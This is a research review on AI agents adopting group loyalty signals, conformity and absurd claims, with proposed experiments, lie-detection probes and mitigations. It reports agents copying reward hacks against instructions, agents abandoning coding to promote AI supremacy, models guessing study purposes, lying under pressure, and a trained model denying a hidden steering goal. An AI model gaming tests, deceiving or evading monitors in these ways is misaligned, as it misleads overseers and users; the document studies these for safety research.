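### Treating one's own kind better

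Lee and Wang studied how agents treat one another over time, and whether they treat people as members of another group. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, simulated 20 agents from two arbitrary groups, Kappa and Tilon, for 500 turns. On each turn an agent met a random peer and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticise it, gossip or stay neutral. When the agents could see the group names, all six of the small open models Lee tested treated their own group better. For example, Llama agents complimented members of their own group about 12 percentage points more often. When Lee hid the names, the difference disappeared.

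Lee also ran a version in which each agent could cooperate or offer alliances in only two of every ten of its turns. All six models showed less favouritism, which fits Chen's finding that it shrinks when generosity is scarce. However, the simulation turned any attempt to exceed the limit into a neutral action, which alone could have reduced the measured favouritism. The agents also couldn't choose whom they met, so the results show how they treat similar agents but not whether they would seek them out.

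Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, had 64 agents in two groups divide points between others, where any gain for one recipient meant a loss for the other. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents. This favouritism vanished when the researchers told them the other group was entirely human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether its members were really human. Similarly, Soffer and colleagues found that models discounted wrong answers from other model families but did not significantly discount those from humans. Both teams suspect that models have learned a special rule about deferring to people or treating them well.

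The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment lost nothing by favouring their own side, so Chen's criticism of free choices applies here too.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents copy each other's misconduct as well as their generosity. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In most of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

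The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In a separate experiment it saw an accepted cheat 84 times, and each time it reported the faulty test.

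Several results count against the idea that the agents cheated to fit in with their team. They cheated about as often when the cheating teammate recommended the cheat in the team chat (53 of 84 agents) as when it didn't (54). Vaid also told some agents working alone that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no teammates to please. In a comparison group with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

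Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, and that it also shows the agent a method that works. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, which suggests that the method also mattered. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it.

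Honest teammates could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke early. In one experiment with no labels on the code, one cheat in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But when a cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

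Applicants that copy the absurd sentence from successful applications might likewise conclude that it is allowed and that it works. But Vaid's agents copied code that solved a problem they couldn't solve honestly, while an applicant could often find a team without lying.

### Public agreement and private views

An agent that copies its group does not necessarily believe what it copies. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss policies such as a compulsory return to the office, and told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy. Between 64% and 94% of these agents, depending on the model, did not oppose it publicly. When one participant then objected openly and asked whether others had concerns, opposition rose sharply in 48% of the scenarios for GPT-4o and in at most 26% for each of the other seven models.

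Members of this group seem to profess what they don't believe, but much of this effect came from the prompts. YS told the dissenting agents that most others seemed to support the policy and that they wanted to "fit in and not be the difficult one". Removing both instructions lowered the conformity rate to between 52% and 92%, which is still high. However, the scoring counted neutral statements as conformity, so an agent that kept its objections to itself counted the same as one that praised the policy. YS also assigned the agents their private views as part of a role, and the policies were not absurd.

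*Phantom Consensus* (2026) examines the models' own judgement more directly. Its agents first decided privately, then saw ambiguous public comments from their peers and decided again in public. Across nine models, these comments could lead agents to abandon reliable private judgements and settle on outcomes that the group did not privately support. The agents misjudged what the others thought, so they may have been trying to agree with a majority that didn't exist.

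In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), agents that kept hearing a false claim came to accept it in private but rarely endorsed it in public. According to the paper, most earlier studies found public agreement without a change in private view. An absurd position that spreads among agents might therefore be more common in their private answers than in their public ones, whereas we would expect the opposite if they professed it to show which side they were on.

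### Political personas

In motivated reasoning, a human partisan may accept weak evidence that suits their side and reject strong evidence that doesn't. Models can imitate this when a prompt gives them a political identity. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of personas reading posts by Spanish party leaders, cites work by Dash and colleagues in which political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity. It also cites a finding that left-wing and right-wing personas endorse different persuasive messages.

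*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models without a persona did not reproduce the human pattern of motivated reasoning. This suggests that the bias seen in models given partisan personas comes from playing the role, not from a loyalty the model already has. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that a persona is an experimental condition, not evidence that models have stable political identities.

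Role-playing could still lead an agent to profess absurd positions. If an operator tells an agent to act as a committed supporter of some party or team, it may adopt the supporter's implausible claims as well as the supporter's tone. Such claims would not be affiliation signals unless the agent made them because an audience rewards them.

### Strange creeds spreading between agents

Agents sometimes adopt odd doctrines from each other. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that make an agent pass them on. They had five coding agents work on a shared project with a sixth, whose instructions told it to spread an ideology by private message. The ideologies ranged from whale welfare to the supremacy of AI over humans. In one run, agents stopped coding to work for AI supremacy and wrote in their memory files that they belonged to a "sovereign network".

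The agents' memory entries look more like persuasion or role-playing than a performance for an audience, even when an agent abandons its job for a doctrine it has just heard, which resembles a convert's sacrifice. The memory files worked partly as private notebooks, agents earned nothing from one another by joining, and the researchers had used an automated search to find messages that spread well. The harmful ideologies generally spread less well than the harmless ones. AI supremacy spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

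Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident outside the laboratory involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation found that agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and that there was strong pressure among them to conform. This is evidence that the agents shared a name and norms, but not that any of them gained acceptance by making absurd claims.

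Social networks for agents offer larger samples. On Chirper.ai, people write a short description of an agent, and the platform then runs it without further help. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) collected a year of data on about 70,000 such agents and more than 140 million posts. The agents can follow one another, which is a weak form of partner choice. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents that use toxic language and those that don't are less separated in whom they follow than their counterparts in human networks. Agents with similar habits may have ended up together because people wrote similar interests into their descriptions, not because the agents used those habits to find each other.

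### Crustafarianism

The case that most resembles a group with an absurd creed comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a Reddit-like reputation score called karma. According to Hyde's *Prophet bots* (2026), the site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. Then an agent called RenBot announced that it had founded a religion, Crustafarianism.

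The religion compares an agent that loses its memory to a lobster shedding its shell. Its scripture says, "The Claw reached forth from the abyss and taught Molting". Molting means discarding stale information and keeping what is true. The religion has five tenets, three rituals, 32 verses and an oath for prophets. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found several clusters of religious posts on Moltbook, with keywords such as "holy completion", "infinite context" and "amen".

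People were more involved in Moltbook than *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) suggests when it describes the site as a network with no human users in the interaction loop. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with the right access key could post on behalf of a registered agent. It also reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most famous screenshots from the site either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed there.

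Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a single agent had written most of the posts about Crustafarianism, and that the religion had spread partly through human operators or through a command that installed it. They think it probably did not succeed in spreading from agent to agent on its own. Their findings don't establish whether RenBot's operator told it to start a religion.

Reciting Crustafarianism's verses marks an agent as an adherent, which meets one of the three conditions for an affiliation signal. It is less clear whether anyone treated adherents better. Other agents could have rewarded them with votes, but no one seems to have compared how adherents and other agents fared. Evidence is mixed on whether Moltbook's agents respond to votes at all. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kind of content that got votes, but *Does Socialization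 Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that agents barely adapted to feedback.

The remaining condition is that agents profess the creed because of how others treat them. An agent that professes it because its operator ran an install command does not qualify. RenBot may have been imitating human writing, which includes plenty of scripture and the texts of several parody religions.

The creed is also probably not absurd in the relevant sense. RenBot called it "a practical myth", and many of its sayings are ordinary advice in religious language, such as "Praise the bug report". An agent can recite them without contradicting its evidence, and no adherent is known to have lost work or partners by doing so. The church claims 1,061 adherents on its website, fewer than one per thousand accounts Moltbook had in its first week.

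## How to tell a membership signal from error, imitation or flattery

An agent that writes "the software has never failed" may be signalling membership, misreading the log, copying another applicant or flattering the team. The sentence looks the same in every case, but researchers could separate these explanations by changing who reads it and what the agent gains by writing it. Nobody seems to have done this yet, although most of the methods exist.

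### An experiment with applicants

The experiment could use the team of programming agents and go as follows.

1. Show an agent the log, with its 40 failures in 400 jobs, and ask it several times in private for the failure rate. If it doesn't reliably answer about ten per cent, use a different model, because its later mistakes could be ignorance.
2. Start new copies of the agent. Show each one the log and some past applications, in which applicants that called the software flawless got in more often.
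3. Have each copy write its own application, and count how many make the absurd claim.
4. Repeat this with one change at a time.

In the first change, the team still reads the applications but admits applicants by lottery, and the agent knows this. In the second, only a private grader reads the applications, so the team has to admit by lottery here too. In the third, both the team and outside clients read the applications. In the fourth, the agent earns points for accuracy from someone who tells the team nothing.

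The table shows how each explanation predicts that the claim's frequency will change.

| Explanation | Lottery | Only a private grader reads it | Clients read it too | Points for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the log | No change | No change | No change | Falls if the agent rereads the log |
| Believing what the team said | No change | No change | No change | Little change |
| Playing a role | Little change | Little change | Little change | May fall |
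| Copying other applicants | Little change | Little change | Little change | May fall |
| Flattering the team | Little change | Falls | May fall | May fall |
| Affiliation signal | Falls | Falls | Falls among opportunists | Falls if the points are worth more than membership |

An affiliation signal should become more common when acceptance depends on it and less common when the group can't see it. Suppose 30% of applications make the claim in the original version, 12% when a lottery decides acceptance, and 10% when only a private grader sees the applications. Then 18 of the 30 percentage points depend on acceptance, and 2 depend on the team seeing the application. The remaining 10 have some other cause, such as copying.

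Hiding answers from the user had little effect in the earlier experiment, but its models had nothing to gain by pleasing anyone. The agent here must have such an incentive.

An agent might also flatter the team to get in, which would look like a membership signal in the table. To tell the two apart, the team member handling applications could mention that it thinks the software is poor, although the rest of the team values the claim. A flatterer should then agree with that team member, while an agent signalling membership should still make the claim because the group values it.

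Another control would remove the team and give the agent 10 points for typing the same sentence into a form. If the agent types the sentence as often as it says it to the team, it is willing to state a falsehood for points, and its statements to the team may have nothing to do with membership.

The researchers should also vary the claim. "This is the best planning software on the marketplace" is partisan, but no one can refute it from the log, so it should put off fewer clients. If teams accept applicants who make either claim, an agent that wants to be accepted should choose the partisan one, and switch to the absurd one only when teams prefer it. An agent that makes the absurd claim even when the partisan one would be enough is probably copying or confused.

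Detecting a difference in rare claims requires many runs. If the claim appears in 1% of applications in one version and 0.5% in another, researchers need about 2,400 applications per version for the expected difference to be even twice its standard error.

### Habits left over from training

The predictions in the table assume that the agent responds to the situation described in its prompt. But training could have given it a habit of making the claim to anybody, in which case hiding the application from the team would not affect whether it makes the claim.

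*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers could tell the applicant that teams no longer trust anyone who calls the software flawless. An applicant that is working out what the team wants should then stop making that claim, while one acting from habit may continue.

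The habit still counts as an affiliation signal if the agent acquired it because teams rewarded it. Researchers have to control the training to establish that. They could train two copies of a model on the same example applications, one in a market where the claim helps applicants get in and the other in a market where a lottery decides who gets in. Imitation should affect both copies about equally. If the first copy later makes the claim more often than the second, even to a private grader, the reward is probably responsible. The researchers could then remove the reward and continue training. The claim should gradually become rarer if making it still loses the agent clients.

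### Testing the teams

The claim is an affiliation signal only if the team treats the speaker better for it, so the team needs its own test. Researchers could give team agents pairs of applications that differ in a single sentence, drawn from these four:

- "The software has never failed."
- "This is the best planning software on the marketplace."
- "I admire this team more than any other."
- "The software failed in 40 of the last 400 jobs."

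The most important comparison is between the first two sentences, which favour the same side but differ in absurdity. The third is there because the absurd claim is also very strong praise, and the team may simply like praise.

The researchers would record which applicants the team admits, how much of the budget they receive, and how long the team expects them to stay. If the team takes the absurd claim as proof of commitment, it should expect applicants who make the claim to stay longer. It should also give the claim more weight when it knows outside clients have read it.

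This test would also measure q, the share of teams that demand the claim. In the earlier example, a committed applicant benefits from making the claim only when q is above 0.4, so researchers could estimate before training whether it is likely to spread the custom. They could then check whether applicants that make the claim stay longer. If they don't, the team is rewarding a signal that doesn't help it identify committed applicants.

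### Private questions

Comparing what an agent says with what it believes helps to rule out some explanations. If the agent privately reports a ten per cent failure rate but denies it publicly, it hasn't misread the log or been persuaded by the team. If the agent believes what it says, it may still be signalling membership, because a signal can be sincere.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, which has 1,500 examples. Each pressures a model to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement. The researchers also ask the model the same factual question three times without the pressure, and if it can be answered yes or no, they add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts that belief counts as a lie. Another model scores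 the results, and its scores matched human scores in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. More recent figures are much lower, but the scoring has changed too. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on a version of the test that doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. So it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to greater honesty.

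Scores also depend on how researchers treat evasive answers. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *MASK*, a model counts as honest if it dodges the question or has no stable belief. Such responses make up roughly 25 to 35% of the total, and honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%. An applicant that avoided mentioning the failure rate would therefore look honest, though it may have done so to please the team.

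MASK doesn't cover the claims that matter most here. Ren and colleagues left out silly examples, such as a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese, because these may not lead to real deceit. They also left out matters of opinion. When a MASK prompt supplies the facts, as the log does here, the benchmark doesn't measure the model's belief. A signalling experiment that skipped this measurement would count a sincere believer as a liar.

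Unrealistic test prompts are another problem, because a model that treats the whole situation as fiction may say false things without meaning to mislead anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet MASK's prompts in real use, and most found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

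When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed. A prompt that tells an agent it is a proud member of the team might likewise change its belief about the software.

An automated detector can compare what an agent says with what it believes. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested one that inferred a small model's belief from its answers to five private questions, then compared that belief with what the model said under pressure. The detector scored between 0.946 and 0.993 on three parts of the MASK benchmark. The score measures how reliably it ranks a lie above an honest statement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one part, 11 of 13 false alarms came from cases where the model had continued a user's draft that contained the false claim.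 An agent asked to finish its team's press release could set off the same kind of false alarm.

### Bets and later actions

A bet can test what an agent believes without anyone asking it. Suppose the agent can win 1 point if the software's next job succeeds and lose 20 if it fails. At the logged failure rate of ten per cent, the bet loses 1.1 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so an agent that accepts the log should refuse it, while one that really thinks the software never fails should take it. The team mustn't see the bet, because accepting it in public could be another display of loyalty. Payment can also affect more than honesty, since in the human studies it sometimes made people look things up or think harder.

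The agent's later work provides a similar test. If the agent loses 1 point for checking a plan and 20 for a failure that nobody catches, checking is worthwhile whenever failure is more than 5% likely. An agent that calls the software flawless and still checks every plan probably doesn't believe its own claim, unless it checks everything out of habit.

Making the claim could itself change what the agent does next. Researchers can test this by running two copies of the agent that differ only in whether the claim appears in their record, which is impossible with people. If only the copy with the claim stops checking, the claim has affected its behaviour.

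### Looking inside the model

Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what AI systems are doing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A probe is a small program that learns to recognise something, such as a lie, from a model's activations instead of its written reasoning. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes.

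In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained a statement the model should have known was false. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone. In one test, they took exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint that led it to change its answer. For all but the smallest models, the best probes almost perfectly distinguished answers that matched the model's original answer from those that didn't.

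Another test used questions closer to partisan claims. Models developed in China sometimes repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects, even when it is false, and sometimes answer truthfully. On 90 such questions, the probes scored at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that another model had judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier. The models weren't trying to join a group, so the result shows that probes can detect political falsehoods, but it doesn't show why a model produces them.

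Probes do less well when a model takes on a different character. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free-tier customers. The probe scored 0.997 on the model's denials of the hidden goal to business customers, but only 0.75 on its denials to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that in its free-tier character the model may in some sense believe the denial. An agent that takes on the character of a loyal team member might likewise call the software flawless without setting off a probe.

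von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on characters with absurd beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. The table shows how well four of the probes separated true answers from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. In the first column of scores, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed just by noticing which prompt the model had. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. In the third, the true answer broke an instruction about formatting and the false one obeyed it.

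| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Chats that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts and falsehoods | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts and falsehoods, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes had partly learned to detect obedience instead of truth, and scored far below chance when the two conflicted. A team that demands the absurd claim is in effect giving the applicant an instruction, so such a probe might rate the applicant's obedient falsehood as true. The last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid this problem, did much better. But on another model, one of the older probes passed all the tests for such confusions and still scored 0.171 when both answers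 followed the character's prompt. Other confusions therefore probably remain.

### Agreement and praise inside models

A lie detector can't distinguish flattery from signalling, since both can involve saying something false. Researchers might do better to look for specific kinds of flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that models represent three behaviours separately: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user lavishly.

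The experiment used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models knew. Each behaviour's direction in activation space was the average of the activations in examples that showed it, minus the average in examples that didn't. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer.

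Adding or subtracting one of these directions in the activations changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other two almost unchanged. The steering results also held in two smaller models. So a model trained to stop praising people might still agree with their mistakes, and a test for either behaviour could miss the other.

This suggests a further test for the applicant, whose claim praises the software and may also match the team's opinion of it. Researchers could suppress the directions for praise and for false agreement, then check whether the claim still becomes more common when acceptance depends on it. If it does, flattery is a less likely explanation. But the study's examples were simple, and its researchers had added the praise to the responses. Nobody seems to have looked for a separate direction for showing membership, and there may not be one.

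### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of the odd statements agents make are affiliation signals. A test catches 90% of the signals (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the other statements (its specificity). Out of 10,000 odd statements:

| | Signals | Other statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
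| Test raises an alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Test stays silent | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. The true share of signals is unknown. If it is one in a thousand, fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

Real detectors have the same problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had a nearly perfect score of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. If those rates applied to a set of statements in which 1% were signals, about 22% of the alarms would be correct at the looser threshold, and only 16% at the stricter one because it misses so many more of the real signals.

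A second test helps if its errors differ from the first test's. Applying another test with the same accuracy to the 585 flagged statements would leave about 81 signals and 25 false alarms, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the second test adds little if role-play causes false alarms in both.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing conditions instead of judging individual statements. The test flags 5% of statements when none are signals and 5.85% when 1% are signals. If the false-alarm rate is the same in both conditions, the difference is evidence of signals, but researchers need about 5,700 statements per condition for it to reach twice its standard error.

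### Agents that guess the purpose

A model may recognise an experiment on loyalty and act out the expected result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined 576 simulations from 350 papers that used language-model agents to study social behaviour. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for such studies: agents should have varied profiles, real interaction and memory; researchers should control them as little as possible; agents should not know the study's purpose; and the results should be compared with real human data. Only 14 simulations met all six.

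When six recent models read the instructions from these studies, they correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. For studies of conformity and peer influence, which are especially relevant here, the figure was about 84%. In an earlier pilot with 39 papers, older models were correct in 50.8% of cases. The problem may be getting worse as models improve, though the pilot used different papers.

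The same six models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the result. This figure is rough, because GPT-5.6 Terra objected to 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash to only 27%. Steering can change a study's results. When the auditors removed an instruction to show confirmation bias from a study of fake news, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another study, agents knew who was friends with whom and adjusted their relationships to fit a well-known theory of friendship. When they had to work out the friendships from conversation, the share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. But a study of how networks grow gave much the same pattern after the auditors redesigned it.

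*The PIMMUR Principles* applies its requirements to claims about human societies and exempts studies of how AI agents behave. An experiment on applicants would be exempt, so it wouldn't need human data for comparison. It would still need agents that weren't acting out a theory, and several precautions would help.

- The prompt shouldn't mention loyalty or tell the agent that it wants to fit in. The agent can learn what teams reward from past applications.
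- The researchers shouldn't ask whether the software has ever failed, because a direct question with two possible answers gives the purpose away. A free-form application, as part of a real programming job, is less obvious.
- Separate copies of the agent should read the same prompt and guess the purpose. If most of them guess correctly, the researchers need a better disguise.

A model might still guess that the experiment is about loyalty and produce the pattern in the table. The researchers could guard against this by setting up some markets where teams favour applicants that exaggerate the failure rate of the team's software, for example by claiming that it has failed on every job. Stories about loyalty would lead a model to expect praise for the software rather than an absurd insult. If agents learn to make the insulting claim when it gets them accepted, and drop it when the team can't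 see it, they are probably responding to acceptance rather than following a familiar story.

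## How to discourage such signals

If tests like these showed that applicants call the software flawless to get onto teams, the marketplace might punish the claim. But a moderate punishment could make matters worse by turning the claim into better proof of loyalty.

### When a fine backfires

In the earlier example, once membership is worth 20, even opportunists gain by making the claim, so teams learn nothing from it. Suppose the marketplace then fines every applicant that makes the claim.

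| Fine | Total cost to a committed applicant | Total cost to an opportunist | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 15 | Everyone |
| 3 | 7 | 18 | Everyone |
| 7 | 11 | 22 | Only the committed |
| 15 | 19 | 30 | Only the committed |
| 17 | 21 | 32 | No one |

With a fine of 7, an opportunist loses 2 by making the claim, while a committed applicant still gains 9. Teams that had stopped paying attention to the claim now have a good reason to demand it. To stop everyone from making the claim, the fine must exceed 16, which is b minus the committed applicant's cost. Any fine between 5 and 16 improves the loyalty test because it deters only opportunists.

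If the marketplace catches only a quarter of the claims, the fine must exceed 64 to have the same effect, and an applicant that honestly misread the log would pay it too. Fines also deter little where new accounts are cheap, because an agent that can open one for 12 will make a claim worth 20 however large the fine is.

A fine works better before the custom has spread. Without a fine, a committed applicant benefits from making the claim once 20% of teams demand it. A fine of 7 raises that threshold to 55%. If 30% of teams demand the claim, the fine makes silence the better choice, and the custom should die out. If 90% demand it, only the opportunists stop making it, while committed applicants continue.

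### Taking away the reward

Reducing the reward has the same problem. If the benefit of making the claim falls from 20 to 10, only committed applicants still gain from it, and they stop only when it falls below 4. But removing the reward completely is often easier than imposing a large enough fine, because a team can't favour applicants for a claim it never sees. It also doesn't penalise applicants that misread the log.

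Developers can discourage such signals by hiding group identity. They can keep raters and agent judges from knowing which side an answer came from, and keep the answering model from knowing which side its reader is on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the second method in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. Their system finds details such as the user's age or religion in a query, asks a language model whether the answer depends on them, and deletes the irrelevant ones before a model answers. An optional last step adapts the answer's tone to the user, but the system discards the adapted answer if its meaning has changed.

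Zhang and colleagues measured how far a model's scores for 18 kinds of user, such as teenagers, Hindus and unemployed people, differed from their average. Deleting irrelevant details about the user cut these differences by 57 to 89%, depending on the benchmark, although most were already below one percentage point. Telling the model to ignore the user's identity was much less reliable. It cut the differences by about 10% on two benchmarks and by 73% on a third, where one model accounted for almost all of the reduction. On the fourth, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, it increased them by 32%.

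None of the 18 identities was a political party or a team, and affiliation is harder to hide because the claim itself reveals the speaker's side. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that models can also infer a user's identity or views from incidental wording throughout a text. It would be safer to show the judge only what the decision requires, such as the applicant's plan for a sample job.

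Developers can also recruit raters from several sides, but averaging their ratings may not be enough. Suppose half the raters are supporters who give an absurd claim +3, and half are opponents who give it −1. The average is +1, so training rewards the claim. If training instead uses the lower of the two groups' averages, the claim scores −1, but either side can then block a true claim it dislikes.

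AI judges can also check answers for even-handedness. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used two such judges to train the model Qwen3-14B. The first compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest reward to answers halfway between. The second rewarded useful answers, since a model can look balanced by hedging or refusing. On matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, the model's score for even-handed wording rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other companies' models tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Another company's model did the final scoring, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned what its training judge rewarded.

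However, a balanced answer can still be inaccurate. If one team says its software never fails and a rival says it always does, the halfway answer is a failure rate of 50%, even if the logged rate is 10%.

### Scoring claims against outcomes

When later events can test a claim, developers can score it by what happens instead of by what anyone thinks of it. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. One example is the Brier score, which charges the forecaster

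(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability of an event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent believes that the software's next job has a 10% chance of failing.

| Stated chance of failure | Charge if the job fails | Charge if it succeeds | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An honest forecast gets the lowest average penalty under this rule, but claiming that the software can't fail adds only 0.01 per job to that penalty, which is very little compared with membership worth 20. The logarithmic rule penalizes absolute claims much more heavily. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is now the probability the agent gave to what happened, so an agent that gave failure no chance receives an infinite penalty when a job fails. Even if the system treats "never" as one in a thousand, the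 claim's average penalty is about 0.37 more per job than the honest forecast's.

These charges are the same for committed applicants and opportunists, so adding them to a large reward for loyalty could backfire, as the fine of 7 did. A scoring rule helps most when it replaces approval, for example when teams see an applicant's forecasting record instead of its opinion of the software. It can't score claims that no event will test, such as "this is the best team on the marketplace."

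### Choosing partners by results

Teams can choose members by their work. The marketplace could give each applicant a set of trial jobs and show teams the results without the application letter. Trials have to be fairly long, though, because in a trial of 20 jobs, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will beat one that succeeds 90% of the time in about one case in eight. With results that noisy, teams may want to go back to reading letters.

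The agents that choose the new members also need the right incentives. Developers should base these agents' rewards on the jobs the team later completes, rather than on their teammates' ratings.

Teams will have less need for absurd claims of allegiance if they can tell in another way whether an applicant will stay. Trial jobs show only competence, but a verified credential could link an applicant to a long record of staying with its teams. Suppose half of all applicants are committed. Without such a record, an informative claim could raise a team's confidence in an applicant from 50% to nearly 100%. If the record already makes the team 95% sure, the claim can add at most five percentage points.

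Newcomers have no track record, but a team can reduce its risk by giving them a small share of the budget at first and increasing it as they stay longer. An opportunist that leaves early then takes little with it, and the team has less reason to ask for proof of loyalty at the start.

### Training models to ignore the audience

An agent applying to join a team has to know which team it is, so developers can't always hide the audience. They can instead use consistency training to teach the model to give the same answer to every audience. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first had a model answer plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the user had expressed a preference for a wrong option. This made several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic without lowering their accuracy on a test of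 general knowledge. A second version, which matched the model's internal activations instead of its words, worked about as well.

In the applicant's case, the plain question would be what the software's failure rate is, and the other prompt would be to write an application to a team that admires the software. Training would push the model to report a failure rate of ten per cent in both answers.

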